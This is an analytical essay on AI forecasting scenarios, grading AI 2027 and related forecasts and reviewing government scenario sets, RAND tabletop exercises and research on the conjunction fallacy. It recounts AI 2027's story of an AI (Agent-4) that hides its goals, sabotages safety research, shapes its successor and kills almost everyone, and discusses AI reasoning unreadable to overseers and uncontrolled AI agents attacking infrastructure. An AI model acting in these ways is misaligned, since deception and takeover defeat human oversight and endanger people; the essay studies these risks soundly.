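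Agent-4, the superhuman researcher, has goals its developers did not intend, and it secretly sabotages research that could reveal them. OpenBrain's safety team finds suggestive evidence but no proof. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when China is only two months behind.

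In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's, and officials come to depend on the new system's advice. Robot factories multiply in 2028. A treaty between the United States and China then puts a merged AI in charge of both countries' interests, but neither country's original AI was trustworthy. In 2030 the merged AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the second ending, the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans remain in control.

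The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They added the second ending to show what success might look like from the same starting point, and said it was not a recommendation. For a while they also tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but Lifland said they could not make the necessary international politics seem realistic. Their difficulty reflects their own assumptions and is only weak evidence that such politics are unrealistic, since writers with a different view of diplomacy might have found the ending easier to write.

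### How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project updated the grades in August. The table includes some of their results and Todd's October revenue comparison.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
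| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Leader's advantage over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 7 months |
| China consolidates its AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |

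Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the numerical results within categories first and concluded that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A simple average of all the predictions gave 75 per cent, and the median was 84 per cent. They preferred the 65 per cent figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than what AI can do with it.

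Some of the rise to 70–90 per cent in August may come from a change of method, because the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had scored poorly. AI's contribution to AI research scored lowest by far. One author wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this quantity directly, and that the score was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025.

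The authors use the pace to make a new forecast. The story reaches full coding automation about 21 months after publication. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, full automation would take 28 months and arrive in mid-2027; at 60 per cent, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. The calculation assumes one constant average pace for everything, although the table shows that revenue was well ahead of schedule and Chinese policy had not followed the story at all.

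People outside the team have checked some of the early predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was about one month behind the scenario, and that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. This was too generous, because scores on SWE-bench Verified had still not reached the predicted 85 per cent at the end of the year.

Revenue is the clearest case of events moving faster than the scenario. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Anthropic reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to reports cited in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic had started the year at $9 billion and overtaken OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue was just over $40 billion a year in August, close to the scenario's $38 billion for September. The error therefore came more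 from failing to foresee that a second company would grow so quickly than from misjudging the original leader's growth.

The authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. They had expected far more Americans to name AI as a leading problem, but the survey they chose showed no increase. They suspect a different measure would have captured a real change. They may be right, but choosing a new measure after seeing the result would make the prediction a much weaker test.

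### What has not come due

Most of the events that made *AI 2027* famous happen after December 2026. *AI 2027* describes its forecast up to that point as much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Accurate predictions so far therefore support those extrapolations more than the scenario's later events.

AI speeding up its own development connects the two halves, and recent evidence on it conflicts. In August the authors judged this speed-up to be well behind the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it was five months ahead. Eleven days later, Naam compared the scenario's projected time horizons with figures for real work inside AI companies, and found the projections 111 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 114 times longer than Google's. Both findings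 could be correct, since a company might gain a lot of speed by giving AI very many short tasks. But in the scenario AI also takes over long projects, and the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 3 in January 2027 to 50 in September, which even a correct estimate for November 2026 cannot confirm.

Claims about AI's goals will be harder to grade, even after their dates have passed. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the type of goals that Agent-4 has in the story. The main difficulty is that the AI in the story hides its goals from its developers. A company that found no sign of deception in 2027 might have a trustworthy AI or a skilful deceiver. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI systems, would have to improve before anyone could tell which.

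A related technical prediction in AI 2027 is easier to check: by April 2027, leading AI systems will reason in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in English. AI 2027 says that if the systems that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misaligned goals will be much easier to notice, and its story would be more optimistic and different in important ways.

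Only one of the scenario's predictions about government conduct has had an early test, China's consolidation, and it failed. The consolidation matters to the plot because it puts a large share of the country's computing power in a protected site. That protection helps the Chinese project survive American cyberattacks in 2027, and its survival is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. Without the consolidation, the United States might have a longer lead and more time to investigate. However, American companies are closer together than AI 2027 assumed, so fear of a domestic rival could put the same pressure on the committee. The theft may also be easier than in the story. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that standard, although they allowed that model weights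 in particular might be better protected.

The grades cannot yet show which ending is more likely, because both follow the same events until the vote in October 2027.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", covers a period that is nearly over. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three years. By its row-by-row scores, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The share that were right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

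The successful predictions include the size of the largest training runs in 2024 and AI companies' ability to earn back their training costs within about a year. Claims about technology did better than claims about society. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It was not fully independent, because the evaluator changed several scores after consulting Lifland. Some of the successes were easy to predict, such as growing excitement about AI in 2022.

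Kokotajlo assessed the later years of his forecast in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had expected developers to have models write notes to themselves before answering and to combine several models that check each other's work, and both practices became common. He had also expected AI assistants to become widely useful in 2026 without visibly affecting economic growth. He underestimated the number of chatbot users, which he had put at hundreds of millions. His worst error was predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would divide Americans into political camps with separate online services by 2026. He also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

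His prediction about AI agents was right, but he was wrong about how developers would build them. He expected them to train language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Someone grading only the outcome would give the prediction full marks, even though anyone who had used the scenario to decide which research to fund would have backed the wrong approach.

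This record makes *AI 2027* more credible than a first attempt would be, but not by as much as it might seem. People remember the 2021 scenario because so much of it came true, and nobody has graded a representative sample of the AI scenarios written that year. The scenario's accuracy also declined after the first year, which matters because the dramatic part of *AI 2027* starts almost two years after publication.

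### Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes an extended argument rather than telling a month-by-month story. He forecast AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an inevitable race between the United States and China for which the world was unprepared.

Graders disagree about its clearest mistake. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a March evaluation in which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, picked its forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. That error looked smaller by August. No single AI developer had reached $100 billion, but You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion.

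*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) instead singled out as wrong the prediction that open-source models would fade. It rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The error about open-source models has wider consequences than the error about revenue, because guarding laboratories does little to protect a country's technological lead if its rivals can download models that are nearly as good.

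*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both identify 2027 as a likely year for AGI. But their agreement adds little evidence, because their authors had worked at the same company and followed the same trends, and Kokotajlo could read *Situational Awareness* before finishing *AI 2027*.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2027* promised policy recommendations in later work. The AI Futures Project published them in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks people should do, which it presents as the least bad plan it knows of. The plan's central element is an international agreement to control the pace of AI development. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an agreement of this kind.

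Comparing *Plan A* with events would be a poor test of it, because governments could ignore a good recommendation and the scenario would then not come true. It is better to ask whether governments could be persuaded to take each step, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether the agreement would still work if AI progressed faster than expected. Work on the plan has produced one tool that helps with the last question. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training of the leading company's model to estimate how much a limit on computing power would slow progress.

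The plan already looks harder to carry out than it did in July. Four months after publishing it, its authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which would leave little time to negotiate a treaty. They had also been unable to write a plausible long pause into *AI 2027*. They present the pause as a recommendation, so they don't have to show that it is likely, but anyone who wants to adopt the plan still needs to know how it could happen.

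### AI as Normal Technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, appeared in the same month. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through society. Even if invention is very fast, organisations take time to change how they work, and safety requirements slow the use of AI where mistakes could have serious consequences. They also expect people to keep control, with a growing share of jobs consisting of directing and checking AI systems.

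Their essay is an argument with no dated storyline, so much of it is harder to grade. Its claim that AI will spread slowly can be measured in principle. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. This faster adoption is still compatible with a transformation that takes decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict more specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks: forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the people work in teams with simple software, and persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction is close to being tested, since AI systems had roughly matched skilled human forecasters by the summer of 2026. A large and lasting AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute it, but a small lead would be open to dispute because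 Narayanan and Kapoor did not define "meaningfully".

The two camps differ less over the prediction about persuasion than one might expect. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. In its story, AI gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, done exceptionally well, and through useful advice. Officials who follow this advice believe that they are serving their own interests, so experiments on whether AI can argue people out of those interests would not test the danger the story describes.

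A takeoff in 2027 would quickly refute the central claim of *AI as Normal Technology*, while a quiet 2027 would provide only slight support for it, because it describes a process lasting decades. A quiet year would show that the dates in *AI 2027* were wrong, but its authors could reasonably reply that they had always given later medians and allowed for a slower takeoff. To test their broader view against Narayanan and Kapoor's, both sides would need to say in advance what they expect to happen if AI can do nearly all the work of an AI researcher by, for example, 2030. *AI 2027* would predict a sharp acceleration in research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the need for real-world testing and organisational change to slow it down.

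### Whether detail persuades or clarifies

The most common objection to *AI 2027* is that it reads like science fiction, and that a vivid story persuades people beyond what its evidence supports. Clara Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Asterisk, had this reaction to parts of it. Its authors wanted some of this effect, although it doesn't make the events in the story any more probable. Lifland said they chose a scenario partly because it "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and because people are more likely to read it to the end.

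Kokotajlo replies that writing out the details can correct an author's beliefs, by showing that a possibility that sounded absurd consists of reasonable steps, or that one that sounded plausible has gaps in the plot that the author cannot fix. He regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts. Detail also helps people find out where they disagree. Two people can argue about "fast takeoff" without noticing that they mean different things, but a reader of *AI 2027* can accept the superhuman coder in March 2027 and reject the superintelligence in December. The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios and invited people to branch off from the point where they thought the story first went wrong.

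This is a good defence of the scenario as a tool for critics, and several have used it that way. Naam could test the story's task lengths against data from inside companies only because the authors had published a curve. The defence is less convincing for someone who reads the story once and does not open the background forecasts, where the authors discuss most of their uncertainty. That reader learns what Agent-4 is trying to achieve, but not that the authors thought those goals unlikely. Lifland said that one reason for writing two endings was to avoid seeming too confident. But both endings include an intelligence explosion, so the only doubt the second one adds is about whether humanity survives it.

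## Scenario sets and tabletop exercises for governments

Foresight teams write several scenarios together and ask how a policy would do in each, because a plan tested against a single scenario, such as *AI 2027*, may fail if events go differently. The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, whereas most scenarios in a set must be wrong, because they describe different futures for the same years. Governments and research organisations also run tabletop exercises, which can show that nobody has a plan for a crisis, even if the crisis never happens.

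### How planners build a set

Planners begin with a decision and a period, such as how a country should regulate AI up to 2030. They list the forces that could affect the decision and pick out the important ones whose outcomes are uncertain. Important forces that are nearly certain go into every scenario as background. They then combine the uncertain forces, discard combinations that make no sense, and write a story for each one they keep.

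Herman Kahn developed scenario planning at RAND in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack used it in the early 1970s to prepare managers for a sharp rise in the price of oil, which came in 1973. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of a game about AI, includes a short history of both uses.

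The simplest scenario sets combine two variables, each with two possible values, to get four scenarios. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, summarises five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, by how fast AI progresses and whether a few actors or many control its development. Two variables are easy to remember, but these two leave out whether the United States and China cooperate, which is the main difference between two of the scenarios.

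The centre's own team used many more. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, call the technique morphological analysis. They started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and cut these to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For automated AI research, the answer is "yes" if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. For a safety agreement, it is "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on the most powerful models.

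Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed these down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that could not go together or did not matter for policy, since ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, for example, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority unless AI was speeding up its own development. The four exclusions it describes leave 210 combinations. The team then cut these to about ten by grouping similar ones and choosing the most relevant to policy, so most of the selection came from its judgement of what mattered rather than from checks for consistency.

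The team also chose to exclude some combinations that are logically possible. It assumed that, without a treaty, no developer could be a year ahead of all its rivals while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the leader is American, but a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both, so the rule excludes that future.

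The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, do not lead to large-scale misuse. It thought these futures were plausible but less useful to policymakers. A ministry using the set to assess a ban on open-weight models would therefore test the ban only in futures where misuse occurs, which would make the ban look better than it should.

Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts, and their comments changed at least one story. The team had assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the final version includes both endings.

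### Four sets about advanced AI

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI is, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on with each other. In one scenario, highly capable open-source models behave unpredictably, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm. In another, companies use narrower systems to replace workers, and the public turns against AI. In a third, there are so many moderately capable systems, some built for crime, that the authorities cannot keep up. In the fourth, very general systems become part of everyday life before anyone can test them for all their uses. In the last, "AI Disappoints", the best systems are only slightly better than those of 2023. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the UK team also used morphological analysis.

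The OECD's trajectories to 2030 are narrower, covering only how far AI capabilities will advance. In the four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. This makes them easy to compare with measured trends, but planners who want to consider who will control the technology, or how rival countries will behave, have to add those questions themselves.

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings, that range from a new AI winter (a long period of little progress or investment) to an intelligence explosion. In the Plateau, AI stops improving much. In Big AI, progress is steady and a few companies come to dominate. The Diplomacy scenario leads to international limits on AI, the Arms Race divides the world between the United States and China, and Take-off leads to superintelligence.

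RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios that vary in how centralised AGI development is and how the United States fares as a result. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) highlights three of them: "Cold War 2", "The New '90s", and "The Corked Bottle", in which a malfunction leads to a halt in AGI development.

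None of these sets gives probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding them but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take every future seriously and think about the decisions that lead there. This is reasonable if a planner is only looking for futures in which a policy fails, but deciding how much to spend on preventing the failure also requires a rough probability. For example, a safeguard that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss in only one scenario is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 2 per cent chance of happening. Without stated probabilities, readers may treat five scenarios as equally likely, which nothing in the method supports.

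Scenarios without probabilities can still help people see where events are heading if they include measurable quantities. The Centre for Future Generations projected scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, from a 2024 baseline of 0.75. In its gradual scenarios the score rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year, while in Take-off it reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported an actual score of 1.13, much closer to Take-off. The match is approximate, because the centre describes its figures as illustrations, not predictions, and Epoch AI used a lower starting score. One year of fast progress on one benchmark also cannot rule out a plateau starting in 2027.

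### What the sets vary and what they leave out

In this table, "none" means that a set has no scenario built around the possibility.

| | UK, 2023 | OECD | Centre for Future Generations | Pavel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | End date fixed at 2030, capability varies | End date fixed at 2030, capability varies | Pace varies, in stories that run as late as 2032 | AGI arrives, date not varied |
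| Speed of takeoff | Not varied separately | Only as faster progress | Sudden takeoff considered, then dropped as a core factor | Not varied |
| Concentration of ownership | Varied | Not varied | Varied | Varied |
| International cooperation | Varied | Not varied | Varied | Only as part of the outcome |
| Prolonged stagnation | AI Disappoints | Progress stalls | The Plateau | None |
| Financial crash | None | None | Considered, then dropped as a core factor | None |
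| Deliberate slowdown | None | None | Diplomacy | The Corked Bottle |
| AGI that stays inside a laboratory | None | None | Allowed by a definition, but no scenario | None |

Three of the four sets include a stagnation scenario. One of these, "AI Disappoints", can no longer happen as written because AI systems in 2026 are already far better than those of 2023. If progress stalled now, the world would still have systems that can do a day's skilled software work, along with any problems they cause. The Centre for Future Generations describes such a case in "Decentralised Mayhem", one of two endings to its Plateau scenario, in which AI-driven cyberattacks continue after progress has slowed sharply. In the other ending, "A Bright Winter", a large training run in 2027 brings only small gains, and nobody trains a bigger model in 2028.

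Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of a long stagnation: technical limits, too little computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. The cause matters more to a government than these sets suggest. The Centre for Future Generations put a global economic crisis on its original list of 25 factors, then dropped it from the core nine because a crisis would affect AI mainly by cutting off the money for larger models. That makes sense for forecasting AI's capabilities, but if a credit crisis stalls AI, the government also has to cope with bankrupt companies and falling tax revenue, just as it needs money to retrain workers or take over half-built data centres. It might then be unable to afford a plan that would have worked after a technical plateau.

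In both sets that include a deliberate slowdown, an accident triggers it. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident late in the 2020s sharply slows the growth of training runs. Progress then continues cautiously under licence in one ending, while in the other, "Unstable Pause", competition ends the slowdown. The slowdown in "The Corked Bottle" also requires a malfunction. These scenarios can help a government plan for the weeks after a disaster, when public support for strict limits might be high, but they are less useful for negotiating limits before anything has gone wrong.

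None of the scenario sets has a scenario centred on AGI that exists only inside the company that made it. The Centre for Future Generations' set comes closest, because its definition of automated AI research includes a capability that nobody has deployed. The omission is serious because AGI would probably exist at first only inside the company, and a government might then have to act on the company's word. RAND gave players this problem in one of its exercises.

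### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND first used its "Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers later adapted them to attacks on information systems. Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. RAND ran that exercise six times in five months, revising it as it went.

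The new series is based on the view that governments will mostly respond to AGI one crisis at a time. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the United States to manage mainly through policies made in advance. It can still prepare for particular crises, and the exercises are meant to show what information, capabilities and plans it would need.

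Each exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the US National Security Council. A facilitator, in the role of National Security Advisor, chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options from their fictional staff and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Some groups then work backwards to find out what could have prevented it. Notetakers record which judgements the advice depended on and what the players wished they had.

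Rich Girven of RAND reported in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios over the previous year, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total. This works out at 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of its simulations in the hundreds. RAND has described three of the scenarios in detail:

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | What the advice depended on |
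|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months; a US company then says that it has AGI and asks for government support | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage, and how much time is left |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, officials trace it to AI agents that nobody controls | Who was responsible |
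| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups seek similar weapons | Whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or go after particular groups |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought the government had, and therefore what they recommended. The report mentions two common definitions, AI that matches people at every intellectual task and AI that can quickly become superhuman. Someone using the first definition might expect China to benefit gradually as it put the system to work, leaving months or years to respond, whereas someone using the second might think a lead of a few weeks could be decisive. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI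 would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The players also weighed the dangers differently. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Better intelligence would not settle that disagreement, but it could help players judge the technical claims of a foreign government and an American company, which they had no quick way to check.

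In Robot Insurgency, the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI agent would require rapid cooperation with China to shut down networks before it spread. The government could not do all of these at once, so players in every run called for a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have broken into and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

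Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, including robots and the control systems of power and water plants. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. Companies own many of the machines, and some are foreign-made, so officials would need the manufacturers' help. In two of the runs, players worried that built-in shutdown switches would create security and civil-rights problems.

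In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that their 119 participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation depends less than most on how likely the scenario is, because early warning would also help in a natural pandemic.

RAND deliberately mixed officials with other kinds of player, which affects how much weight the results deserve. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency exercises, and 11 of those 17 were in a single exercise. Another exercise had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The findings therefore combine the views of people who have attended the kind of meeting being simulated with those of people who study such meetings.

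The script may also have produced some of the agreement between groups. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario already had the government considering military action and the shutdown of digital systems, so the players were likely to discuss both. The details they added, such as the lack of an inventory of vulnerable machines, are better evidence of a gap in preparation than the fact that every group discussed a shutdown.

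### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is more like a strategy game. It began as unstructured role-play, and its designers added formal rules after the first half of 2019. Facilitators ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. Teams choose what AI research to pursue and how to treat their rivals, and the facilitators decide what follows. One team's choices therefore change the situation the others face, whereas RAND's players get the same second turn whatever they recommend in the first.

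The facilitators found that races between the teams were destabilising, that teams often made international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a team can lose its lead if a rival steals its technology. Teams that believed they were falling behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it deploying transformative AI. According to Axios, the developers say concern about this has been rising.

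The game starts with several teams competing to build advanced AI, so the frequency of races in it is not evidence that real countries will race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also lists raising awareness of catastrophic risks as one of the game's two purposes, along with exploring possible futures. The teams' responses to the race are more informative. If people who start out wanting an agreement repeatedly fail to keep one, a diplomat can examine why each agreement failed. But the published findings come from the facilitators' observations, and a facilitator might remember a dramatic missile strike better than an uneventful game in which the treaty held.

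### The AI Futures Project and other exercises

In the exercises that the AI Futures Project ran while preparing *AI 2027*, participants played AI systems as well as companies and governments. The main published result is the scenario itself, which does not show which events came from the players and which from the authors. *AI 2027* and the exercises are therefore not independent evidence for each other.

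Having someone play the AI lets a game explore deception, because the player can pretend to cooperate. But if one or two people play all the AIs, those AIs will have only one or two sets of goals. In reality, companies might run millions of copies with different instructions, and those copies could work against each other. A game with more AI players might go very differently, and comparing the two versions would show how much the danger depends on the AIs acting together.

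Other exercises have included more government officials or had players represent foreign governments. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the country's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, with participants from government, universities and business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about China developing AGI, in which players took the roles of China and of American agencies such as the CIA. They had to decide whether to believe incomplete intelligence and what response would be proportionate. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five RAND exercises to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks where governments are too slow.

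### What an exercise can test

Exercises are good for finding missing plans, missing information and unclear authority. If officials want to disconnect a water plant and nobody knows who may order it, the government has found a problem it can fix. One run is enough to find such a gap, and the finding is useful even if the scenario never happens. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026. The fact that no such attack took place does not count against the exercise, because RAND did not predict one and the United States could still lack a plan for shutting down infected machines.

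No number of exercises can show how likely a crisis is. All 52 of RAND's runs involved a crisis because RAND wrote one into the scenario. An exercise also cannot show that a recommendation would work unless the exercise's rules correctly model the recommendation's effects. In RAND's format, players never see the consequences of their advice. In Intelligence Rising they do, but the facilitators' beliefs about diplomacy and technology determine those consequences.

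Simplified rules can also affect the advice. Unless a scenario says otherwise, RAND tells players to assume that technology and its weaknesses are much as they are today. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents can take over factories around the world, while the defenders have roughly the tools they have now. In reality, the companies and governments under attack would probably have AI of similar ability, so the players may have been too pessimistic about fighting back.

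Real leaders may not behave as players do. Nobody in a two-hour exercise risks a war or loses an election, and people attending an event called "Day After AGI" will suspect AI sooner than officials would on an ordinary day. Involving people who hold the relevant jobs helps somewhat, because they know the procedures and each other, but they still know that the crisis is imaginary. Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, organised a planning exercise across government agencies on how an AI arms race with China might develop.

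Organisers could learn more about players' reasoning by changing one thing at a time. Predd and colleagues observed that players with different definitions of AGI gave different advice, but the players held those definitions before the exercise. Someone who already favoured a tough policy on China may have preferred a definition that justified it. If RAND randomly assigned half its groups one definition and half another, a consistent difference in their advice would show that the definition itself mattered. The same design could test the effect of lead time, by telling some groups that China was three months from AGI and others that it was two years away.

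## Experiments and surveys that test scenario thinking

Psychologists ran experiments on scenarios decades before *AI 2027*. They found that a detailed story can inflate the probabilities people give, but that working through several stories can reduce overconfidence. Researchers have since asked forecasters to consider AI scenarios, but mostly as assumptions for other forecasts, which does not test whether the scenarios improve people's judgement.

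### The conjunction fallacy

At a forecasting congress in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and also suspend relations with the United States that year. The first group's average answer was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. The second answer should have been lower, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gives a reason for the suspension, so the combined scenario is easier to believe even though it is less likely.

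In the best-known versions of the experiment, people see both options together, and critics have objected that participants may read the shorter one as "a suspension *without* an invasion". That misreading cannot explain the analysts' answers, because each analyst saw only one option.

Suppose an AI scenario has five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely. The chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, but a reader who finds every step convincing may think the whole scenario is about 80 per cent likely.

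The steps in a scenario are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that AI greatly speeds up AI research, and that each of the five steps is 95 per cent likely if it does and 35 per cent likely if it does not. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all five rises from 33 to 58 per cent. Other relationships between the steps could put it anywhere from zero, if exactly one step always fails, to 80 per cent, if the steps always occur together. If the author's 80 per cent for each step already takes the earlier steps into account, the probabilities can be multiplied, which again gives 33 per cent.

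People who know about the conjunction fallacy can overcorrect. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is evidently stronger than people thought, and should have much better than even odds at the sixth. Similarly, someone who imagines that AI has already automated coding should estimate the next step's probability in that world instead of reusing today's estimate.

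### When considering more possibilities makes forecasts worse

Planners often recommend writing several scenarios to avoid fixating on one. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports experiments that tested this advice on experts, who thought through possible futures for countries such as Canada. As they broke the possibilities into more specific ones, they raised the probability of one after another without lowering the rest enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes eventually added up to more than 100%.

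Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same pattern with a simpler question in 1994. Students estimated that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States were due to natural causes. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73 per cent. Naming a possibility brings to mind reasons why it might happen, which raises people's estimate of it, and they seldom lower their estimates of the alternatives to match.

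Scaling the probabilities down until they add up to 100 per cent still leaves them distorted. Suppose an expert gives the status quo 70 per cent and three kinds of upheaval 10 per cent each. After a scenario exercise, the expert keeps the status quo at 70 per cent but raises the upheavals to 30, 30 and 20. The total is now 150 per cent, and dividing everything by 1.5 lowers the status quo to 47 per cent, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

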